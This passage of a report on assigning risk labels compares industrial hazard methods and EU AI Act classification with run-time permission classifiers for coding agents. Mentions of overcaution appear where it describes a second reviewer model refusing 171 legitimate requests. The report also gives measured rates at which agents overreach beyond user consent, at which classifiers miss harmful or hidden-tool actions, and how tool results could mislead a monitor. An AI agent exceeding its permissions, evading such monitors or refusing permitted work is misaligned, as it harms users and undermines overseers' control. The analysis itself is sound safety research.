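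AI agents are newer than petrol tanks, and people know less about how they fail. Suppose the retailer's agent has made 1,000 database edits without a disaster. The retailer can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about three in 1,000. It can't treat the risk as zero, because an agent that caused an average of one disaster in every 400 edits would still have about an 8% chance of getting through 1,000 without one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need about three million clean edits, and it might have to start counting again whenever the model changed.

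Gasiola and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to collect less data if it can treat harms it hasn't observed as impossible. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring companies to use the upper end of the plausible range of risk, so that a company with little data would have to assume a higher risk.

Safety analysts typically set the failure probability of software to 1 because they have no good figure for it, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. The retailer could do the same by assuming that the agent will eventually try the worst command its permissions allow, then calculating whether the filter, the backup and the reviewer are good enough on their own. Those safeguards are easier to test than the agent. This may be the best use of LOPA for AI, although it would make almost every powerful agent look dangerous, including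 the ones that work well.

Harm to people's rights is harder to calculate because there is no agreed unit for it. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the harms it covers include discrimination and loss of privacy. When the European Commission prepared the Act, it concluded that it couldn't put a monetary value on the effect on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. That amount compensates one person for one transfer, and it gives no basis for comparing a data transfer with an unfair rejection for a job.

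Even the probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single decision or a year of them. Suppose a hiring tool has a fault that makes it unfairly reject one applicant in 100,000. The probability that it harms any single applicant is tiny, but if it assesses a million applicants a year, it will unfairly reject about ten of them, and the chance that it harms at least one is over 99.99%. Both probabilities are correct, so a provider that wants a low label would quote the one for a single applicant, and a campaigner would quote the one for the whole year.

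### Putting numbers on the AI Act

Gasiola and colleagues argue that people can still quantify risk under the Act without putting a price on everything, because severity can be a ranking. A court ranks two interests when it decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, and many such rulings together show roughly how much weight each interest carries. Other researchers have proposed scales from low to very high, with steps that grow geometrically, so that "very high" is many times worse than "low".

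Combining severity with probability is harder. Multiplying them, as in LOPA, can give a catastrophic harm a low label if the harm is unlikely enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't work that way. For example, it bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how often the technology causes harm.

They propose a "severity-first" method instead. The assessor would first decide how bad the harm could be, and would estimate its probability only if the harm was serious. A low probability could lower the label, but might not remove every duty. The assessor would also weigh the risk against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They interpret the Act as showing that lawmakers did the same.

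This is practical because nobody has to estimate the probability of trivial harms. It also suits new AI systems, since people can often say what an agent could destroy long before they know how often it will. The retailer could already list every tool that can delete data or send money, without knowing any failure rates.

But the method could miss harms that are small but very common. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor who judged severity one post at a time would rule out the harm before anyone counted the posts. To avoid this, the assessor would have to add up the harm across users first, which requires some of the estimates that the method was meant to postpone.

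Their account also doesn't fully match the Act. They treat the exceptions in Article 6(3) as the stage where a low probability of harm can reduce the label. But those exceptions depend on what the software does, and a provider doesn't have to estimate how often it causes harm.

The proposal is a framework that doesn't yet include a formula, thresholds or worked scores. Until someone sets the scales, two assessors couldn't use it to check each other's arithmetic the way two car engineers can with an ASIL. Gasiola and colleagues also recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, so the hiring tool's provider would have to report the ten unfair rejections a year alongside the one-in-100,000 figure.

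## The case for letting software label each action as it happens

A provider, a legislature, an outside assessor or an engineer with a risk calculation labels a task before the agent starts it, but the agent then chooses its own steps. If a customer asks the retailer's agent to fix the address on three orders, it might search two tables, write and run a short script, and email the customer. The next request might lead to a different script. Nobody at the retailer can label every possible script in advance, so some AI companies have software judge each action just before the agent takes it.

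The right label can also depend on circumstances that change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common command programmers use to clear out old files before rebuilding a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can generate again, but in another, with different settings, the same command deletes the source code and its history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about refunds, which an agent may pay only until someone withdraws its permission. A fixed label for "refund" would be wrong either before or after the withdrawal.

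If a company labels every doubtful action highly critical, someone has to read all the requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The first reviewer can read each request carefully, but the second, after approving 300 harmless actions, is likely to approve a dangerous one too. If software cleared the routine actions, reviewers would have more attention for the rest.

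### Who labels what in a coding agent

Coding agents write programs and run them through shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A single command can do almost anything, so the makers of these agents have had to decide which commands need approval. Several parties contribute to how each command is labeled.

| Who decides | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user or employer | Which actions to always allow or always block | Run the code formatter without asking |
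| The vendor | Which actions are safe by default | Reading and searching files |
| The author of an outside tool | How to describe the tool | "This tool only reads data" |
| A language model | Whether to allow what is left | A command that deletes files on a server |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent combines fixed rules with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. The software first checks each action against a fixed list of harmless actions and the user's own rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and calls to outside tools.

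Auto mode limits what users can allow. Many users have written rules that allow any program in a given language to run, which in practice allows almost anything, so auto mode ignores rules that broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets outside. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

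According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the network. If it asks to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent reviews the request. An employer can rewrite part of the reviewer's policy, and the employer's version overrides an employee's.

In both products, people wrote the criteria that the software applies. Anthropic's default instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to a live system. Anthropic's choice of rules now affects many users, because it applies to anyone who leaves the settings alone. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

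### What a tool's author can declare

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. It lets a tool's author attach annotations that describe what the tool does. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four that relate to risk.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite, rather than only add | True |
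| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True |

If the developer of the retailer's database tool leaves out the annotations, the worst-case defaults apply, and an agent product should treat the tool as one that can destroy data and reach outsiders. But many developers leave out annotations, and products vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

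All four annotations are only hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns that agent products "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from an untrusted source. When the protocol's maintainers were discussing the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a product could use a flag it couldn't trust. They compromised by leaving it up to each product how much weight to give the hints. In practice, most products trust a tool because the user installed it.

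This is also self-classification, but by the tool's author instead of the provider. It works well if the retailer wrote the tool. If a stranger wrote it, a wrong annotation can also affect later checks, because Codex uses annotations to help decide which tool calls need approval. Calls to a tool wrongly marked as read-only might never reach the reviewer.

Even an honest author can't express much with four hints. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so the author could reasonably mark a refund tool as non-destructive. None of the hints covers the amount of money, so a $5 refund and a $5,000 one get the same label.

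### How often the classifiers are wrong

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) then ran the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests that left it unclear how much the agent was allowed to change. OpenAI's own researchers report on the Codex reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

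| Test | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff's actions | 0.4% | – |
| Anthropic, agents that overreached | – | 17% |
| Anthropic, sending out data | – | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial cases of overreach | – | 9.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

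The 81% differs so much from Anthropic's figures partly because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests where consent was unclear, which is where the classifier is weakest. Their counts also imply that 51 of the 115 harmful actions that got through never reached the classifier, because fixed rules had already allowed them. The classifier still passed 70% of the harmful actions it did judge. They published in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, so the current rate may be lower.

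In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had only patched known examples.

OpenAI's figure for harmless actions is harder to interpret. Its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. It may have been right not to approve some of the other 0.9%, since users often approve requests without reading them.

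### Choosing which mistakes to make

Auto mode's classifier has two stages, and its error rates with and without the second stage show how much depends on the vendor's judgement. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, then a slower second pass reconsiders only what the filter blocked. The filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second pass cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

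If 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second pass avoids about 810 false alarms but lets about two more dangerous actions through. That trade is worthwhile if a missed action costs less than about 390 false alarms, or about $780 at the retailer's $2 per needless check. A retailer that could lose $25,000 from a bad database edit would do better with the strict filter alone.

Anthropic made this choice for all its customers without knowing what each one's data was worth. The retailer can partly correct for that by adding its own rule against deleting live data. Anthropic has also made false alarms less disruptive than in this example, because the agent is told why an action was blocked and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to step in.

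### Whether people do better

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's first account and 97% in its August 2026 update. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are willing to say no to something they have read.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

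The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. Still, if real users caught three times as much as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of commands, but it doesn't show how well a specialist would do with five requests a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

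Prompts could also be easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files partly to user review, and points out that prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which describes how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of growing trust. A product that treated past approvals as evidence of what users want could therefore learn to allow actions whose prompts users had stopped reading.

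### Shared blind spots and missing context

Anthropic has one Claude model check another, and OpenAI does the same with Codex. If both models wrongly classify an action as harmless, the reviewer will approve it. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, cites data showing that AI code reviewers left fewer comments on code from their own product than on code from others. This is weak evidence, because fewer comments could mean fewer faults, and reviewing code differs from approving a command.

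Trębacz and colleagues reply that a reviewer has a different job from the agent. The agent has to finish a task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. These measures help when the agent is too quick to act, but not when neither model has information showing that the retailer's "test" database contains live orders.

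A second reviewing model from another company might add knowledge, but it can also refuse legitimate work. Jing and colleagues tested combinations of models on 1,215 access requests with known answers. When they added a second model to the most accurate one, the second model blocked the first's only wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests.

They also found that some apparent strictness was malfunction. When asked for a decision in one particular way, a small model gave unusable answers to about three quarters of 160 requests, and the system blocked them all. A company that counted only blocked actions would have thought its reviewer was very careful.

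Missing context is a more practical problem. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not tool results, because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to mislead it. So if an agent cancels a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Including tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, so Anthropic later added only selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public. OpenAI's reviewer does read tool results and can look things up itself.

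Wu and colleagues try to make up for the lack of context by running the command first. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there without network access and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model flags a problem, Caper restores the snapshot. On 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. On 102 tasks with the harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. When the tool was harmless but the tasks were otherwise identical, Caper blocked only 1% of them.

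This seems the best answer to the problem of identical commands with different effects, but it works only for changes that a computer can reverse. The retailer couldn't take back an email or a refund that had reached the customer's bank. It could rehearse a database edit on a copy, provided the database really was a copy, which it wasn't in the Prisma incident.

### When harmless steps add up

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, the retailer's agent might misread the returns policy and pay 200 refunds of $40 each. Each refund looks reasonable and is below the limit for human approval, but together they cost $8,000.

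Tools can combine in the same way. The protocol's maintainers give the example of a tool for searching emails, which is much more dangerous if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages outside the company. An annotation on one tool can't capture this risk, because it depends on the whole session.

Unlike fixed labels, labels assigned at run time can take earlier steps into account. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if an agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. It also checks the instructions when one agent hands work to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat them as the user's own request. OpenAI's reviewer covers less of the agent's work because it evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss harmful behaviour inside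 the sandbox.

The retailer could catch the refund problem without a language model, though, by adding up the day's refunds and stopping the agent at $1,000. This fixed limit would take effect after 25 refunds, even if every one of them looked justified.

### Singapore's advice on who sets the limits

Singapore's government launched guidance for companies that use agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

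It argues that the organisation that deploys the agent should set the boundaries. Senior leaders decide what the agent may be used for and what data it can reach. Product teams turn those decisions into a design, and security teams set minimum safeguards. Users may add limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, but they shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

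The organisation should also decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. IMDA suggests requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. If an agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse it by default.

IMDA prefers fixed limits over a model's judgement, especially for riskier actions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block access to it rather than tell the agent not to use it. IMDA accepts that a model can work better where a risk is hard to define in rules, but recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. A company could therefore use a classifier like Anthropic's, as long as it doesn't depend on the classifier alone to protect the order history.

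IMDA wants companies to check the human reviewers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving actions without looking, so the 3% rate among Claude Code users would be a reason to investigate.

The framework's case studies include both fixed labels and labels assigned at run time. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, reading files needs no approval, while running a shell command does. A user can approve a type of command permanently, but if a later command of that type looks suspicious, the software can require approval again.

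Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now reads each incoming request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. It handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

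This division of work seems sensible because people judge the harm and the software only has to recognise the type of request. But the agent can only be as careful as the scores allow. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible and has someone audit a sample of the agent's decisions biweekly. The company can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but it can't undo what that person has already read.

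## How often assigners agree on the same task

Anthropic and OpenAI could publish error rates for their permission classifiers because somebody had first decided which test actions were harmful. An error rate needs a right answer to compare against, and for most criticality labels nobody has one. A chemical plant can run for decades without the accident that would show its safety integrity level (SIL) to be too low. The EU AI Act has no formula for checking a label, and Gasiola and colleagues note that its criteria are often too abstract to apply without further evaluation.

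Most researchers measure agreement by giving several people the same task and counting how often their labels match. If one engineer gives a hazard SIL 1 and another gives it SIL 3, at least one of them is wrong, but engineers who agree may have made the same mistake.

Two people can agree at a high rate by chance alone. Suppose two of the retailer's employees each pick 10 of the agent's 100 tools at random to rate as high-risk, and rate the other 90 as low-risk. They will agree on about 82 tools, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So an agreement rate is informative only if it is well above what chance would produce.

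### Eighteen machine hazards

Malm and colleagues ran a round-robin test, in which many assessors independently label the same cases. Nineteen assessors, some of them small groups, labeled nine hazards of mobile work machines, such as a loader that loses its steering. Seventeen assessors labeled nine cases from a factory cell with a robot.

Each assessor used the methods of two machinery standards. IEC 62061 assigns a hazard SIL 1, 2 or 3, or no requirement. ISO 13849-1 assigns it a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level a is below SIL 1, levels b and c equal SIL 1, d equals SIL 2 and e equals SIL 3. The test produced 299 assessments with both methods.

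In the mobile-machine part, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 gave equivalent labels in 51% of cases. IEC 62061 gave the higher label in 34% and ISO 13849-1 in 15%. The robot part had almost the same rate of agreement. In two of the 299 assessments, an assessor found that a hazard needed no SIL under IEC 62061, then got the strictest level for the same hazard under ISO 13849-1.

Assessors scored the machine hazards similarly under the two methods. Their average scores had correlations of 0.83 for severity, 0.82 for frequency and 0.71 for the chance of avoiding harm. Much of the difference came from the tables that turn scores into labels. Half of the cells in ISO 13849-1 lead to levels b or c, which equal SIL 1, while only three cells in IEC 62061 lead to SIL 1, and none of them is in the row for the highest severity. Malm and colleagues remark that a good analyst can find a way for almost any hazard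 to be fatal, which may be why assessors chose that row in 108 of 166 answers about the machines.

Under IEC 62061, 13% of the labels were SIL 1, compared with 42% at the equivalent levels under ISO 13849-1. The researchers then redrew the cut-offs in the IEC 62061 table and applied them to the assessors' original scores. The share of SIL 1 labels rose from 13% to 43%, and SIL 2 labels fell from 54% to 34%.

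The published counts also let us calculate how often two assessors picked at random would have given the same hazard the same label. The chance rate in the table below is how often they would have agreed if they had drawn labels at random, regardless of the hazard, in the proportions that the whole group used.

| Comparison | Same label | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor, two standards | 51% | 30% |
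| Two assessors, both using IEC 62061 | 44% | 36% |
| Two assessors, both using ISO 13849-1 | 34% | 30% |

Two people using the same standard agreed with each other less often than one person's labels matched across two standards. A company could therefore change a label at least as easily by sending a different engineer as by switching standards. The last row is the most discouraging because it means the hazard itself had little effect on the exact level an assessor chose.

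In one of the robot cases, an operator walks up to inspect a part of about 2 kg that the robot is holding, and the part falls on him. Using ISO 13849-1, two assessors chose level e, three chose d, three chose c, six chose b and three chose a. Assessors also used all five levels for five of the other hazards.

### Which way the assessors erred

The round-robin test also had reference answers. For the machines, these were worked examples in published standards, and for seven of the robot hazards, they were the judgement of two people who work in risk assessment. Neither set is definitive, since the examples aren't binding and the two experts could be mistaken.

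About a quarter of the labels assigned under ISO 13849-1 matched the reference, and about 70% were within one level of it. Roughly 44% were too high and 30% too low. Malm and colleagues conclude that assessors tended to err on the high side.

The results are less reassuring for the worst hazards, which assessors usually rated too low. Two of the 16 hazards with a reference answer had the strictest level, e. They were the falling part and a loader that loses all steering, possibly in traffic. Of the 36 labels that assessors gave these two, 32 were too low. Nearly everyone rated the mildest hazards too high. The researchers suggest that people with little information avoid the ends of a scale. An assessor who does that will overprotect trivial tasks and underprotect the most dangerous ones, and an average across all tasks will hide both errors.

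Some of the errors may have come from how the cases were written. With ISO 13849-1, assessors matched the reference more often when the description was easier to read, as measured by a standard formula. The correlation was 0.90 for the machines and 0.69 for the robot cell. On the most readable machine case, 12 of 19 assessors matched the reference, and on the least readable at most one did. But each part had only nine cases, and a hazard that is hard to describe may also be hard to judge. The researchers found no such link for IEC 62061.

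In another robot case, someone restarts the cell while a technician is working inside. The description mentioned an instruction to padlock the door open first, and the experts gave the hazard level a, the lowest. All 17 assessors chose c or higher. Malm and colleagues think the assessors overlooked the instruction, though some may have read it and doubted that technicians always follow it.

Expertise didn't consistently raise or lower the labels. The specialists in work machines gave lower labels than average, and the robot specialists gave slightly higher ones, but both groups were too small to support a conclusion.

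The test was harder than ordinary practice in some respects. Assessors typically spent about 40 minutes on all nine machine hazards and usually had no standards or accident data to consult. Assessors given a week and a full set of drawings might agree more often.

### Fifteen fuel depots

Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), of the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, reviewed risk studies that fuel depot operators sent to the British safety regulator after the Buncefield explosion. The operators had used layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how likely a tank was to overflow and what protection it needed. The reviewers collected the figures from 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail.

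The studies first estimated how often something would go wrong that could lead to an overflow, such as a faulty gauge or a wrongly set valve. Their totals ranged from about 0.0002 to about 12 a year, a ratio of roughly 50,000 to one.

Some of this gap reflects real differences between the depots. Most stored petrol, but a few handled kerosene or ethanol, and the fuel arrived by ship, pipeline or rail. Some of the gap probably also comes from how the teams counted mistakes. One team might count every mistake as a starting event and adjust later for the chance that an operator notices it, while another counts only the mistakes that nobody notices. But the gap remains later in the calculations. Before accounting for alarms and automatic shut-offs, the estimated frequency of the feared accident was about once in 26 years in one study and about once in five million years in another.

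Chambers and colleagues also found plain errors. One company used 0.011, the chance that a valve would fail to close when needed, as though it were the number of failures per year. With a delivery every three days, the valve would have to close about 122 times a year, so the figure should have been about 1.3. The company also used a tolerable frequency meant for accidents that kill up to ten people, although its scenario was a single death. The reviewers suggested a target 30 times stricter for that scenario. The company's calculation implied no further protection was necessary, but the reviewers thought a corrected version could call for SIL 1 or higher. The company later decided on a SIL 2 system.

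Another company cut its estimated risk tenfold by giving credit for staff training and the site's fire alarm, though the reviewers said neither belongs in a LOPA. Several teams counted the same fact twice. A team could cite a depot's small staff once to argue that nobody would be near the tank, and again to argue that nobody would die.

Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its answer depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one assumption. The other 14 teams could not tell whether a slightly different assumption would have changed the label.

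The final labels were far more alike than the figures behind them. Eleven of the 15 had a target of SIL 2, one had SIL 1, and three had none. At least one of the SIL 2 targets came from a later company decision, not the original study. The official investigation into Buncefield had already recommended high-integrity protection against overfilling, so consultants may have known roughly what answer was expected before they began. If so, the agreement on SIL 2 is weak evidence that LOPA gives consistent results.

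Two teams can give different labels to what looks like the same task and both be correct, so comparing labels alone can overstate disagreement. *Using LOPA for SIL Assignment* (2011) describes two plants, owned by one company, with apparently identical pumps for ammonium nitrate solution. It reports that the teams at the two plants gave the pumps' protective functions different SILs, and that legitimate differences justified this. It concludes that standards and regulations shouldn't prescribe one SIL for a type of installation.

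### How many AI systems are unclear

In one of the first large attempts to apply the AI Act's categories, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems under the draft versions of the law (*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, 2023). It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

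In 2026, after the law had passed, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* covered 628 German AI startups, using descriptions from their websites. The researchers couldn't classify 69. They rated 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, 48.3% as low-risk, and 26.3% as subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

The unclear share fell from 40% to 11% between the two studies, but the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the final law, because the samples were different and in 2026 language models proposed a label for each product before anyone reviewed it. The 25.4% does not refute the Commission's early estimate that 5–15% of applications would be high-risk. The Commission was counting applications, while the institute counted each startup by its riskiest product, and the startups had about four products each. The institute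 also ignored the exceptions in Article 6(3), and applying them would have lowered the figure.

In many of the 69 unclear cases, the researchers lacked a fact that the maker would know. One startup sells software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function, for example in critical infrastructure, but that information wasn't on the website. Another startup's software tracks people's movements on video for sports clubs and clinics, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it can also identify them.

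### People who apply the Act to real products

Makers know such facts but may not know the law. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested an online questionnaire that helps practitioners place an AI system in one of the Act's categories. The participants were 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven of them each applied the questionnaire to a real AI system from their own work while researchers observed, and the other 67 used it alone.

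Half of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help. Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws apply and require a third-party assessment. Answering it may require detailed knowledge of any of 20 sets of rules, on products from lifts to medical devices.

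The observers also saw people misread questions. When the tool asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited practice, several participants thought about how someone could misuse it, and often chose the wrong category as a result. Others struggled with "safety component" because the AI Act defined it differently from the machinery rules they already knew. Someone who relies on the familiar definition can choose the wrong label without realizing it.

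The main limit of the study is that Schnitzer and colleagues didn't score the 78 labels against right answers, though they recorded how hard people found the task and how confident they felt. They describe one earlier test that did measure accuracy. Hanif and colleagues turned the categories into a decision tree and checked whether people without legal training could classify systems correctly. Schnitzer and colleagues regard the result as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. But Hanif and colleagues used a draft of the Act that lawmakers later changed, so the test didn't measure how well people apply the final rules.

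Experts can disagree even when they accept the same facts. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics researchers to label two open-source systems. All five rated a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. The other system outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and can estimate characteristics of the patient's body. Three researchers rated it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one couldn't tell.

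For both systems, most of the experts accepted every fact the researchers extracted from the documentation. They disagreed about a legal question, whether estimating body characteristics from a scan counts as sorting people by biometric data, and none of the five was a lawyer. The researchers had chosen the scan tool because its label was debatable, so this disagreement doesn't show how often experts disagree in general.

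Legal experience may not make assigners agree much more often. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who worked in legal roles to judge 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices. Three people judged each use, and all three gave the same label for only 48% of the uses. Each person was shown a language model's label and asked whether they agreed with it, which should have made their answers more similar. They agreed with each other most about familiar products, such as mobile payments, and least about new ones and those that track children or elderly people.

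### How well language models do

Companies already ask chatbots which category their product belongs in. Three studies report what percentage of a model's answers matched a reference, but the reference in each study had a weakness.

| Study | What assigned the label | Reference | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinides and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two of the researchers | 85% of 138 uses |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Majority vote of five models | Two reviewers who checked the models' labels | 89.6% of 559 startups |
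| Davvetas and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.2, with the Act's text to search | The category another model had to illustrate | 71% of 339 invented cases |

In the first study, GPT-4's errors were all labels that were too low. It rated about 20 uses as low-risk that the researchers considered high-risk, and an outside specialist on the Act agreed with the researchers. But the researchers did this work before the Act's text was final, and some of their labels would be hard to defend now. For instance, they counted unlocking a phone by face as high-risk, while the final Act excludes software that only confirms a person's identity. Some of GPT-4's errors might therefore not be errors under the current law.

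The five-model vote erred the other way, rating 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk and missing none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk. But the reviewers had seen the models' answers before giving their own, so the absence of misses may overstate the vote's accuracy. They changed the labels of 58 startups, lowering 57 of them. The models may have been too cautious, or the reviewers may have looked hard at high labels, which seemed burdensome, and let doubtful low ones pass. To find out, the reviewers would have needed to label a sample without seeing the models' answers. The 89.6% also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify.

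Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, used almost no human reviewers. They wrote rules for each risk category, had one language model invent products to fit them, and treated the category in the instructions as the right answer. A second model then tried to identify each product's category. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and overuse of a category, it scored 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk ones and 0.45 for minimal-risk ones. It recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk products.

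The test is partly to blame. Davvetas and colleagues admit that some invented cases could belong to two categories, such as a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which they labeled high-risk but could have labeled prohibited. They also based their "limited risk" category partly on the Act's data-governance rules, which apply only to high-risk systems, so a model could lose points for applying the law correctly.

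All the models in the table are older or much smaller than today's best, so the percentages probably understate what a company could get now. Better models won't fix the references, though. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and didn't let either choose the category. GPT-6 Astra proposed facts from a system's documentation, and a fixed program applied the Act's rules to them. This makes the label repeatable, but two of the five experts still objected that the scan tool's documentation didn't support the rule that decided its label.

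A reference can also go out of date. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a set of test questions based on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, less than three months before lawmakers amended it and narrowed the definition of a safety component. An assistant that gives the current answer about a heating controller could disagree with a test based on the earlier text. One of the harder questions in the set avoids part of the problem by asking which provisions someone should read to classify a system.

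### What the disagreement means for each assigner

Outsiders couldn't classify 69 startups, but the makers could presumably have supplied many of the missing facts, which supports having the builder or operator assign the label. The evidence from the large company is much weaker support, since practitioners there knew their own systems and still had trouble with the legal questions. It would be sensible for the maker to state the facts and for someone with legal training to apply the rules. The retailer can do the same on a small scale by having its engineers write down what each tool can delete and having someone else rate it.

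A legislature can produce agreement by naming a use plainly, as it did with ranking job applicants. When it uses a broad term such as "biometric categorisation", readers of the law have to decide what the term covers. Lawmakers could find such terms before a law takes effect by asking a few dozen people to classify a few dozen product descriptions. They could then rewrite the entries on which people disagreed. Even so, agreement would not guarantee a correct label. At the two ammonium nitrate plants, a single fixed label for that type of pump would have ended the disagreement but been wrong for one of the plants.

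There is little evidence on how often outside assessors agree with each other. The British reviewers caught errors that the depots' own teams had missed, which is a good reason to have a second review. But none of these studies gave the same product to two professional assessment bodies and compared the results. Medical device makers can't run that comparison themselves, because EU law bars them from applying to more than one notified body at a time. A regulator would have to arrange it, perhaps by sending the same technical file to five notified bodies. The three public bodies labeled AI scribes differently, which suggests that notified bodies could disagree too.

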